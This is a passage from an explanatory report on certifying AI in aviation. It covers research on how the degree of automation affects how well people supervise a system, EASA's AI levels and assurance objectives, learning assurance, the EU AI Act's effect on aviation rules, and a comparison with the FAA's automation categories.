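They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a number from −1 to +1 that depends on how many pairs of versions have the same order in both rankings and how many have the opposite order. A tau of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score. Tau does not measure how much higher, because a large improvement and a small one count equally.

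| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages fit the lumberjack effect, though results varied a lot between experiments. In five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, performance got worse with more automation. Three showed no clear relationship, and one showed an improvement. The analysts found no intermediate level of automation that kept the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

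The result most relevant to levels came from six experiments that compared automation that helps people analyse information with automation that helps them choose an action. The average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The analysts concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when a machine takes over choosing what to do. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation.

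The figure of −0.90 has a narrow basis, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their taus were −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The results may well be right, but other groups need to test a boundary this important.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives some separate support for keeping a person involved. It compared partial and full automation in a simulated attack. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. However, faster responses do not show that pilots would have caught a wrongly identified target.

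### A test with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system helped them test the plant's pressure relief equipment, and the experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation. At one point a valve failed to close.

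More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they handled the failure. Their situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because the valve broke but the computerised procedures kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation might help more. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails, for instance by suggesting the wrong step. This is their best objection, and it is close to decisive for a regulator such as EASA, which needs to know whether a pilot will catch an AI system's mistakes. The experiment could not test this because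 the computerised procedures made no mistakes.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators had to say which of the plant's readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the questions may have measured general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state.

In their own ratings, crews reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, even though their performance did not change. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore gave these ratings little weight, but Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more. Experienced operators can sometimes keep up their performance by working harder or dropping less important tasks, and they may be right to feel that they have less capacity left for a surprise.

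The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. Suppose more automation made three crews in four perform worse. A simple count of better and worse crews would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test only if at least seven of the eight got worse, which would happen about 37% of the time. A more sensitive analysis may have been possible, but failing to find an effect in so few crews is weak evidence that none exists. The small sample is a poorer explanation for the improvement in situation awareness, which the experiment did detect.

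Finally, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its costs. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

### Why the results might differ

Laboratory tasks are usually simple enough for a student to learn in an afternoon. In their reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so their behaviour is hard to predict from simple experiments. They would prefer to study complex workplaces first and draw design principles from what they find. Their warning is reasonable, but it also applies to their own results, because a nuclear crew working through a written procedure is in a very different situation from a pilot with ten seconds left before touchdown.

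Expertise could also explain part of the difference. Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 tested students and only three tested experts. The analysts found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect. In one of the three, which tested air traffic controllers, more automation had no detectable effect on anything measured.

Experts show some of the same benefits as students. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) tested expert operators with three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation. Automation reduced their workload, and their performance varied least at the highest level. A middle level also gave much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost. The disagreement is mostly about what happens to experts when the automation fails.

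Accident data suggest that this happens to professionals too. In a set of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% involved crews who had lost track of the situation or of what the automation was doing. These cases cannot show how common the problem is, because they leave out the flights on which crews caught a failure in time.

Researchers rank systems by degree of automation, which makes the results harder to compare because a rank shows which of two systems is more automated but not by how much. The step from rank 1 to rank 2 might add a recommendation in one experiment and hand over the whole task in another. The nuclear operators followed set procedures even when they worked manually, so automating the steps may have taken away less of their decision-making than it would in a task without set procedures.

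Both sides could accept a test in which licensed operators do realistic work, the automation itself makes the mistake, and the degrees of automation differ in whether the operator or the automation chooses the action. If operators performed as well with the most automated version as with the others, that would cast serious doubt on the lumberjack effect as a guide for aviation.

### Whether explanations help

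Designers hope to make supervision easier by showing people what a machine is doing and why, which researchers call transparency. EASA expects a Level 2B system to justify its proposals for the same reason. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested transparency in a series of experiments, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*.

Making the automation's workings visible had the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual components. A third experiment did not reproduce these benefits when the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. The researchers therefore advised caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that acts more like an agent.

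A possible reason is that a component has few states to show, so an operator can see at a glance that, for example, an automatic valve is closing because the pressure is low. A machine working through a procedure has a plan, a current step and reasons for each choice, and the operator needs time to read about them all. If so, explanations would help least at Level 2B, and EASA relies on them more at that level than at any other.

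An explanation can also mislead. Suppose a diversion assistant recommends an airport because "the weather there is good", but has used a three-hour-old forecast. The explanation may make the pilot less likely to check. "Weather from 14:00, now 17:05" would be more useful, because the pilot could see that the forecast was old. Manufacturers should test whether explanations help pilots reject wrong advice, because an explanation that only made pilots more willing to accept advice would do harm when the advice was wrong.

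### From assistance to automatic action

The boundary identified in the meta-analysis lies between analysing information and helping to choose an action. This is roughly EASA's step from Level 1A to Level 1B, not the step from Level 1 to Level 2. EASA gives the end user full authority at both 1A and 1B. If the finding holds for pilots, a system that recommends a manoeuvre already needs some of the human-factors testing that people might expect to start at Level 2.

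There is less evidence about the next step, from recommending an action to carrying it out. The weapon-release experiment favours leaving the final action to a person. The record of TCAS II favours automating it, since pilots often flew its advisories badly and an autopilot could fly them precisely. These results can both be right, because leaving the action to a person helps if it makes them check the decision but does little good when they cannot check it, as with a resolution advisory.

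None of this justifies a fixed estimate of how well pilots will supervise a system at a given level. A rested pilot with nothing else to do may supervise a Level 2A landing system better than a pilot in a busy cockpit supervises a Level 1A display.

A learned model can be wrong without breaking down, so the pilot has to notice the error before deciding whether to take over. Most of these experiments did not address this problem. The meta-analysis measured failure mainly as a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. The work on omission and commission errors comes closer, but its best-known experiment used students and a basic simulator.

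Results from medicine suggest that expertise gives only limited protection against wrong automated advice. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when an AI system gave them wrong recommendations.

Learned systems may be easier to supervise in one respect, because their errors may be more predictable than those in experiments. Experimenters usually make automation fail at random, so participants can't learn when to distrust it. But a runway detector might make most of its errors on wet tarmac at dusk, and pilots could learn to be careful then. They would need to experience those errors or hear about them in training, though, and a new version of the model might fail in different conditions.

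People are worse at detecting automation failures when failures are rare. Experiments often include several failures in one session, and people get better at detecting them after the first. An airline pilot might see one serious error from a well-made system in a career, so laboratory detection rates are probably higher than those in real flights.

A useful trial would give each pilot a long, ordinary workload and one realistic error from the actual model, at a moment the pilot could not predict. It would score separately whether the pilot noticed the error, identified it and recovered. Even if 29 pilots took part and all succeeded, we could be 95% confident only that at least about 90% of similar pilots would succeed. A manufacturer that wants full credit in its safety analysis for the pilot's ability to handle such errors would still be relying heavily on judgement.

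## What a level demands in European certification

The less a manufacturer can rely on pilots to catch a learned model's errors, the more it has to prove about the model itself. In Issue 02, EASA uses two scales to decide how much proof it wants. The AI level depends on how the system and the person work together, while the assurance level depends on how much harm a failure could do. EASA calls the two "rather independent", so a system can be at the bottom of one scale and near the top of the other.

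Chapter D of Issue 02 applies both scales to 130 objectives, which are the things an applicant should do or show:

| Group | Objectives | The applicant's task |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | 21 | Describe the users and their tasks, classify the system, and assess safety, security and ethics |
| AI assurance | 63 | Show that the data, model and software are sound, and that specialists can explain the system's behaviour |
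| Human factors | 44 | Help users understand the system, work with it, and recover from errors and failures |
| Safety risk mitigation | 2 | Decide whether the remaining doubt calls for extra protection, and provide it |

Few applicants would need to meet all of the objectives. Fourteen of the human-factors objectives apply only to systems that people speak or gesture to. Another five objectives cover reused, bought-in and surrogate models. A surrogate approximates another model, as the ACAS Xu neural network approximated a table.

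EASA marks each objective with the AI levels it applies to (1A and above, 1B and above, 2A and above, or 2B alone). It also marks whether, at each assurance level, the applicant must meet the objective with independence, must meet it without needing independence, or may choose whether to meet it. Independence normally means that someone other than the author checks the work.

### One diversion assistant at two AI levels

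Suppose a diversion assistant recommends an airport and the pilot enters the new route by hand, which makes the assistant Level 1B. A second version uses the same model but enters the route itself and turns the aircraft unless the pilot stops it, so it is Level 2A. Assume that a bad choice of airport is a major failure condition in both versions, so both are at assurance level C.

Going by the wording of the objectives and EASA's definitions of the levels, the two versions compare like this:

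| Objective | Level 1B | Level 2A |
|---|---|---|
| State how closely the user teams up with the system (CO-01) | No teaming | Cooperation |
| Allocate the tasks (CO-04) | The pilot enters and flies the route | The system does both under the pilot's direction |
| Give useful explanations at the right time (EXP-12, EXP-15) | Before the pilot enters the route | While the pilot can still stop the turn |
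| Request a cross-check if procedures require someone to validate the system's decision (HF-04) | Does not arise, because the pilot decides | Can apply to the change of route |
| Assess the risk of lost skills (ET-08) | Choosing airports | Choosing airports and entering routes |
| Consider extra protection (SRM-01) | Less likely to need it | More likely to need it |

HF-04 is the clearest addition, and several other objectives become harder to meet. EASA's marks determine the formal list of additions, which may be longer. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller shows some ethics objectives starting at Level 1 and others at Level 2. The wording alone does not settle the level at which some objectives start to apply. HF-01, for example, requires the system to build its own representation of the situation, which would help an assistant that only recommends almost as much as one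 that acts.

The comparison is artificial because it holds the severity of a failure fixed. Connecting the assistant to the flight controls could make its errors more dangerous, which would also raise the assurance level. Some of the added work would then come from the greater danger rather than from the higher AI level.

In an annex to Issue 02, EASA anticipates that systems at Levels 1A, 1B or 2A will not affect the European certification rules. The boundary between assistance and automatic action is hard to draw, but misclassifying a system may therefore have little consequence for its manufacturer.

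### The jump to Level 2B

Moving up to Level 2B adds more requirements. Six objectives (HF-03 and HF-05 to HF-09) belong naturally at this level because they cover the abilities that define collaboration, from sharing awareness of the situation to changing the division of tasks. Under HF-06, for example, the system should identify a problem in abnormal operations, along with its cause, a solution and the likely consequences, and should respond to the pilot's counterarguments.

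At Level 2A, a manufacturer mostly has to prove more about the system it has already designed, while Level 2B requires it to design a more capable system and prove that the new abilities work. Those abilities will often need more learned components, each of which needs its own assurance.

If the automatic readback put Boeing's taxi system at Level 2B, Boeing would have to make the system able to spot a pilot's poor decisions and renegotiate tasks during taxi. Those are strange requirements for a simple system that has slightly too much independence. Adding a button for approving each readback would be much cheaper. The cost of meeting Level 2B may also explain why EASA was willing to make an exception to its own rule and leave the system at 2A.

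EASA also expects Level 2B to need new guidance, revised rules on crews and their procedures, and possibly changes to the certification specifications. In March 2024 it wrote that Level 2B and Level 3 would probably need breakthroughs in communication and reasoning, but the technology has moved quickly since.

### One landing display at three assurance levels

The assurance level can rise while the AI level stays the same. In each case below, a display shows the pilot where the runway is, the pilot flies by hand, and the system is at Level 1A. The severities are illustrative:

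| Use of the display | Effect of a wrongly drawn runway | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| On a clear day, with the runway in full view | Minor: the pilot sees the mismatch at once | D |
| In haze, with the runway faint until late in the approach | Major: significantly smaller safety margins | C |
| As the main guidance until shortly before landing | Hazardous: much smaller safety margins | B |

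As the assurance level rises, some optional objectives become required, and some that were already required must be met with independence. For example, a team that could once check its own image labels might need someone else to check them. The same display could become much more expensive without any change to its software, because pilots rely on it more.

EASA will initially accept only AI constituents that contain no items at IDAL A or B. An AI constituent is the part of a system that contains the model, along with the hardware and software that support it. EASA says it set this limit because it has little experience with its own guidance and because there are still no methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels of criticality.

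EASA also bars applicants from reducing the assurance level of an item inside an AI constituent. In conventional design, a manufacturer that builds in two independent protections can sometimes develop them less rigorously. Inside an AI constituent, it could not add a second neural network to lower the first from level B to level C. The rule seems wise, because two networks trained for the same job may fail on the same difficult images.

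The limit on assurance levels is a bigger obstacle to the watched landing than the AI level. Automatic landing is one of EASA's examples of Level 2A, which needs no new certification rules. But a steering error close to the ground can be hazardous or catastrophic, so a learned component that steered the aircraft would normally need assurance level B or A, and EASA would reject it. Daedalean's display, at AI Level 1A, could face the same obstacle because EASA accepts that its errors could contribute to hazardous failures.

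The limit is stricter for air traffic control software. Chapter D puts IDAL C for aircraft in the same column as SWAL 2, the second-highest software assurance level on the ground. The initial limit allows IDAL C but excludes SWAL 2, and EASA does not explain the difference there.

EASA seems to be keeping some limit on how critical an AI system can be. It told Halldale that its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets such a limit initially. The proposal also prevents safety-related systems from learning in service, so manufacturers would retrain a model on the ground and release it through a controlled change. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 sets strict criticality limits on off-the-shelf models such as large language models.

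### How learning assurance works

Most of the objectives on AI assurance concern learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the learning process and adds evidence that the model will perform well on new inputs. For the runway finder, it goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers write down what the network has to do and define its operational design domain (ODD), a detailed version of the operational domain for the part that contains the model. The ODD might give ranges for distance, visibility and the height of the sun.
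2. They collect images from across the ODD, check the labels, and divide the images into three sets. They train the network on one, use the second to compare versions during training, and keep the third back for the final test.
3. They train the network, record the settings, and show that they can reproduce the result.
4. They test it on the third set. They also check that small changes in an image do not cause large changes in the answer, and that the network copes with adverse conditions such as glare.
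5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again. A conversion that stores each parameter less precisely could move a runway corner by a few pixels.

The diagram for conventional development is V-shaped, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

Under objective LM-04, the applicant has to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. These limit how much worse a model might do on new inputs than on inputs its developers have already seen. A simple bound for a finished model, known as Hoeffding's inequality, uses *n* independent test images. With confidence 1 − δ,

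true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

Suppose the network gets 1% of 10,000 test images wrong. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most about 2.2%. Cutting the margin to a tenth would take a hundred times as many images.

The bound holds only if the test images are independent and resemble those the aircraft will encounter. Thousands of frames from one approach to one runway provide little more evidence than a few would. The result is also an error rate per image, while the safety targets are per flight hour. To connect the two, an engineer has to work out how often a run of bad images would get past the tracking software and mislead the pilot.

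An average error rate can also hide conditions in which a network often fails. A network that is wrong on 1% of all images could be wrong on every image of a wet runway at dusk. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps within the ODD. The paper suggests dividing the ODD into small cells and checking the data in each. If each parameter is split into ten intervals, three parameters give 1,000 cells and ten give ten billion.

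Engineers can remove the cells that describe impossible conditions, such as a midday sun on the horizon, and can argue that neighbouring cells are alike. But the proof of coverage then depends on their judgement about which conditions matter, and that judgement may be wrong if the model behaves in ways they don't expect.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can certify every possible input. Mathematical proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks can cover whole regions of inputs, but they are much harder to apply to camera images, partly because someone would have to define a runway in terms of pixels.

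EASA has yet to settle which AI-related data count as part of the approved design and when a change is major or minor, and it may need new guidance on both. If a manufacturer retrained the runway finder with 500 extra images of snow, the code would stay the same but nearly every parameter might change. Treating this as a minor change would be risky because the new network could do better in snow but worse in other conditions.

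### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability gives the end user relevant information, in appropriate detail, when they need it. Development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a technical account, which they have weeks to study.

During the assisted landing, the message "low confidence: sun glare" might be enough for the pilot. An investigator would want the images, the network's outputs and the software version, so EASA also requires the system to record operational data. A map of which pixels influenced the network could help the investigator but would only distract the pilot.

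An operational explanation meets EXP-12 if the user can judge from it whether a decision or action is appropriate.

Two other objectives provide some of the information needed. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate a level of confidence in its output, and EXP-05 requires it to check that its inputs are within the conditions it was built for. A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate, so about nine in ten of the runway positions marked "90% sure" should be correct. Even with an accurate figure, the pilot cannot tell which positions are wrong.

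EASA seems to expect too much in ethics objective ET-02, under which the system should bear "no risk" of creating over-reliance. The experiments on complacency suggest that any aid that usually works creates some over-reliance. Waller's slides indicate that EASA plans to move over-reliance into human factors, where a manufacturer could measure and limit it instead of promising to eliminate it.

EASA accepts that engineers may never fully understand some models. If gaps remain in learning assurance or explainability, the applicant can add safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that shuts off a suspicious output and hands over to conventional equipment. The higher the AI level or the criticality, the more likely EASA is to expect this. But a monitor can't make up for a missing safety, security or ethics assessment, because the applicant can't design good protection against hazards it hasn't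 looked for.

### Credit for preventing accidents

Certification traditionally assesses the effects of a system's failures and gives no credit for accidents the system prevents. According to mefby, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 would change this. If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one. An EASA governance board would judge each case. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and it could not take a system below a set minimum.

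This would be a change from Issue 02, in which EASA allows no reduction inside an AI constituent. If EASA also kept its limit on level B, a reduction from B to C could make an unacceptable system acceptable. Only the draft exists so far, so the effect will depend heavily on the final wording.

The case for the credit is that excessive caution also leads to deaths. Suppose a system would prevent ten accidents in ten million flights and cause one, a net reduction of nine. If less rigorous development doubled the number it caused, the net reduction would still be eight. If rigorous development delayed the system by five years, flights during those years would go without its benefit.

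Nobody knows whether less rigorous development would double the number of accidents or multiply it by twenty, because assurance levels specify development work and engineers have no reliable way to convert that work into an error rate. The board would be weighing an estimated benefit against an unknown increase in accidents, and the estimate would come from the manufacturer, which has an incentive to overstate the benefit.

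In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The credit is compatible with this if the expectation concerns the total number of accidents, but it is harder to defend if passengers expect every system on board to meet the usual standard. The case for the credit depends on whether a system's benefits can excuse a different kind of failure in the same system.

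Proposed Issue 03 also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather real-world data. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours in a year with a runway finder whose output nobody uses. If it has no serious failure in those 300,000 hours, and the hours are typical of later use, its true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ 300,000 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, at 95% confidence. That matches the limit for a major failure condition. The same fleet would have to fly for 100 years without a serious failure to reach the limit for a hazardous one.

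Shadow operations suit the lower assurance levels. They do not test whether pilots would trust the system's output too much, because pilots never see it.

### From the AI Act to aviation rules

Issue 02 is guidance, so it creates no legal duties. The pressure for new rules comes from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Those requirements cover risk management, data, transparency and human oversight (Article 14).

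EASA originally planned a new set of AI rules called Part-AI. EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), from an advisory body of member states, record that EASA had cancelled this plan in favour of detailed specifications, which it called a "soft law approach". EASA wanted flexibility and wanted to use aviation's existing approval processes.

According to the minutes, Article 108 covers airworthiness, drones, and air traffic management and navigation services. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, sets out a plan to write a general framework and supporting guidance first, then adapt the rules for those areas, and finally deal with others such as aerodromes. It lists 17 affected regulations and frameworks.

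NPA 2025-07 proposes the general framework for Levels 1 and 2. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March and that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, which will cover the individual areas. Level 3 is further behind and has only the draft concept paper.

Article 14 may limit how high the levels can go. In slides on the scope of Issue 03, EASA treated a possible "Level 3C or 4" for autonomous AI as uncertain and left it for future work, if Article 14 allows it.

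The EU's Digital Omnibus regulation changed the Act's timetable in 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that have their own EU laws.

Aircraft manufacturers will get their detailed duties from aviation rules, so neither date is a simple deadline for them. The delay mainly gives EASA more time to finish those rules.

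The dates could matter more for AI elsewhere in aviation. EASA told member states that it was working with the European Commission to extend Article 108 to other areas, such as continuing airworthiness, so that the Act would not apply to them in full. If that fails, a tool that grades student pilots, for example, might fall under the Act's rules on education from December 2027.

### Objections from pilots and member states

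The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes any framework that could be read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. That position would rule out Level 2B, which EASA defines as giving the system partial authority. Taken literally, it would also rule out much of Level 2A, including an autopilot built with machine learning that makes small corrections without human approval.

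The association would have a stronger case if it objected only to authority that pilots can't effectively supervise, since pilots already accept conventional automation whose decisions they can override.

The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions. EASA, by contrast, wants as much explanation as the task requires, and would use monitors and backups to cover some of what remains unexplained. The association's standard is clearer but would exclude most large neural networks. EASA's would allow some of them, but it depends on the monitor catching errors that the developers did not foresee.

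EASA told Halldale that its proposal balances faster progress for low-risk uses with stronger oversight for critical ones. This addresses concerns about recklessness better than those about authority.

Member states raised more practical concerns at the meeting in November 2025. Spain asked about the extra work for national authorities and the need to train inspectors. EASA replied that its current focus was on design, not national authorities, though later expansion might require training. That reply is incomplete, because EASA itself says in Issue 02 that inspectors need awareness training and that end users' licences should account for AI.

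Cyprus worried that the rules might be out of date by 2027. EASA said it was trying to speed up and was issuing special conditions for current technology in the meantime. Broad rules should also stay current longer than detailed ones, but they leave more for each applicant to negotiate.

### Missing standards and first approvals

Manufacturers also lack an agreed engineering standard. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. They are writing a single standard for systems that use machine learning. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. EASA expects to draw on such standards when setting out accepted ways of meeting its objectives.

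In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. A public consultation on the standard also opened in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the same status on 2 October.

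In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA says it can handle the first applications without waiting for all this. It can use special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design, and documents that record how a project will address a certification question. It can base both on the concept paper, so guidance with no legal force can set the terms of an approval.

Waller's slides list visual traffic detection among the concrete uses of AI in aviation. In this use, a computer looks for other aircraft in camera images. If the system only shows pilots where other aircraft are, it belongs at Level 1A. Approving it would test learning assurance on a real product but reveal little about how EASA would treat systems that act automatically. EASA's conference paper names no approved airborne system and says that industry is already exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

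Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050. For Level 2A, his account is hard to reconcile with Issue 02, in which EASA thought that existing technology might be good enough and that the certification rules would not need to change.

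## American and international schemes compared with the European one

The FAA has no levels for AI. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), a ten-page statement of principles, sorts automated tasks into four categories, whether or not the machine contains AI. It covers every kind of aircraft, from drones to airliners. The FAA finished the framework internally in September 2025 and published it later, according to Broderick's *FAA Releases Aircraft Automation 'Framework' Principles*. The agency calls it an initial step that it will refine with industry and other regulators, and does not appear to have revised it since.

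### Four categories of task

A task's category depends on what the automation can do, whether the pilot has to monitor it, and whether the pilot can do the task instead. The landings in the last column are illustrations, not the FAA's examples:

| Category | Automation can perform the task | Pilot must monitor | Pilot can perform the task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes | The assisted landing |
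| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | The watched landing |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes | A landing that the pilot need not watch but could fly |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No | The unattended landing |

The FAA uses the category to help decide how reliable the automation must be, and distinguishes between integrity and availability. Integrity means the automation does not go wrong unnoticed, and availability means it works when needed. If the pilot does not have to monitor a landing, nobody may notice an error, so the automation needs high integrity. If the pilot cannot fly the landing, nobody can take over when the automation stops, so it also needs high availability. Alternative automation can therefore have lower availability than autonomous automation, which must behave properly in all possible operating conditions.

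The category also affects what pilots have to learn. For a supervised task, pilots must be able to perform the task and recognise when the automation is doing it badly. They should in principle need less training for an autonomous task that they can't perform themselves, but the FAA says it has no method for determining which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need.

Alternative automation may be the hardest category to use safely because it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot has to perform the task when it doesn't. A pilot who has not been watching a landing would then have to take it over with little idea of how it was going. The FAA's definition does not require a warning or a minimum time to take over, so those requirements would have to come from other rules or from the approval of the particular system.

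The FAA's three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, but the FAA names only four. Some of the unnamed combinations make little sense, but one fits EASA's drone-fleet operator, who might have to watch for alerts and be able to end a flight but have no means of steering. Flying the drone would not count as supervised automation, which must let the pilot perform the task. Calling it autonomous would ignore the operator's ability to intervene. The FAA could treat ending the flight as a separate task, but EASA's Level 3A describes this arrangement more directly.

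The schemes also classify emergency systems differently. Garmin Autoland fits the alternative category because a pilot can cancel it and land by hand, whereas EASA would put a version built with machine learning at Level 3 because it can land when the pilot is unconscious. EASA's classification is safer here because an unconscious pilot cannot take over when the automation reaches its limits, so the emergency landing needs the reliability of an autonomous task.

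### Scales that the FAA considered

The FAA says it introduced its own terms because aviation has no standard vocabulary for automation, and existing levels mostly describe how far a machine has taken over a control task, such as steering. It wanted categories that separate what the automation must do from what the pilot must do, and that also cover information tasks, such as calculating how much fuel a flight needs.

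In *Enough Fluff*, FAA researcher William Kaliardos argues that people often confuse "automation", which has a simple definition, with "autonomous". The FAA avoids the term "autonomous aircraft" because a regulator cannot set suitable requirements without knowing which tasks are autonomous.

The categories are not stages every aircraft is expected to pass through. According to Head (2025), who reported on an FAA preview of the framework, the agency assumes neither that full autonomy is inevitable nor that automation is always safer. EASA, by contrast, based its main levels on the order in which industry expected to build AI systems.

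The framework's list of scales includes J3016, which the engineering body SAE International wrote for road vehicles. It has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation). The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for supervision. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions but may ask a person to take over, while a level 4 car may have no steering wheel or pedals.

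Aviation has borrowed a lot from J3016, the road standard. *Infrastructural Requirements and Regulatory Challenges of a Sustainable Urban Air Mobility Ecosystem* (2022) describes a six-level scale for drones that Drone Industry Insights, a market research company, based on J3016. Aviation bodies also use the road standard's term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated function is meant to work.

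J3016's level numbers do not correspond to EASA's. J3016 allows warnings at level 0 because the person still does all the driving, but EASA assigns Level 1 to a machine-learning system that warns a pilot. At J3016's level 2, a car helps with steering and speed while the driver watches the road, whereas EASA's Level 2 can include a virtual co-pilot that handles the radio and deals with failures.

A scale based on who drives the car also leaves out some of a pilot's work. A car that reaches the limits of its automation can often stop at the roadside, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, and its crew may have to negotiate a new route with a controller in the meantime.

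The FAA also considered breaking automation down by function instead of using levels. It cites TR1-EB, *Autonomy Design and Operations in Aviation: Terminology and Requirements Framework*, from the standards organisation ASTM International, as recommending this approach. For the watched landing, an applicant would then describe separately how the system finds the runway, chooses a path, moves the controls and decides to go around.

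ASTM's later guide F3758-26, last updated in July 2026, helps designers analyse how an aircraft's functions are redistributed as automation increases. Applicants can use the results in early discussions with the FAA, so that both sides share a vocabulary. The results can also help the people who will fly the aircraft or assess its safety to understand the design.

A certifier learns more from such an analysis than from a single number. But the analysis includes no threshold for requiring extra evidence, so the applicant and the regulator still have to agree on one. The FAA's categories are a compromise because they describe individual tasks but sort them into a few groups.

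### AI as a form of automation

The FAA calls AI-based systems "a form of automation", so using AI does not change a task's category. If a neural network replaced a conventional autopilot and did the same job under the same supervision, the task would stay in the supervised category. Under EASA's scheme, the conventional autopilot has no AI level, but the neural network would be at Level 2A.

The FAA treats AI differently when it comes to proving that the system works. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains how. The roadmap followed two years of meetings with industry, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

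Like EASA, the FAA starts from the problem that nobody can trace a trained network's weights to a written requirement. It expects its existing performance-based regulations to work for such systems, but says the guidance on software and complex hardware is inadequate.

The FAA wants engineers to handle the interaction between pilots and AI separately, as an ordinary human-factors issue, unless AI creates a risk that other automation would not. This avoids making manufacturers prove more about a neural network than they would about a conventional autopilot with the same behaviour. A weakness of EASA's scheme is that its human-factors objectives for AI do not apply to conventional automation that could confuse pilots just as badly.

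The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. For example, pilots may find it harder to predict when a learned runway detector will fail than when a rule-based one will. This human-factors problem comes from the way the detector works, so under the FAA's exception a manufacturer would also have to address it as an AI issue.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed while in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It avoids the common terms "offline" and "online" learning because people might think "online" refers to the internet.

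Suppose a manufacturer trains and tests a runway detector, then installs identical copies on 100 aircraft. The detector is learned AI. It remains learned AI if the aircraft record images and the manufacturer uses them to train a new version on the ground, as long as the manufacturer assures the safety of each version before release. If each aircraft instead adjusted its own detector after every landing, the fleet would soon have 100 different detectors, each slightly different from the one the manufacturer tested.

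The manufacturer of a learning system would have to prove that the learning process was safe. A detector might improve at its home airport but get worse elsewhere, or learn from mislabeled images. The FAA considers this a research topic and suggests it may need new rules, such as active monitoring or repeated certification.

EASA has reached much the same position on learning in service, including whether to let a model change during flight, although the two regulators describe the human role very differently.

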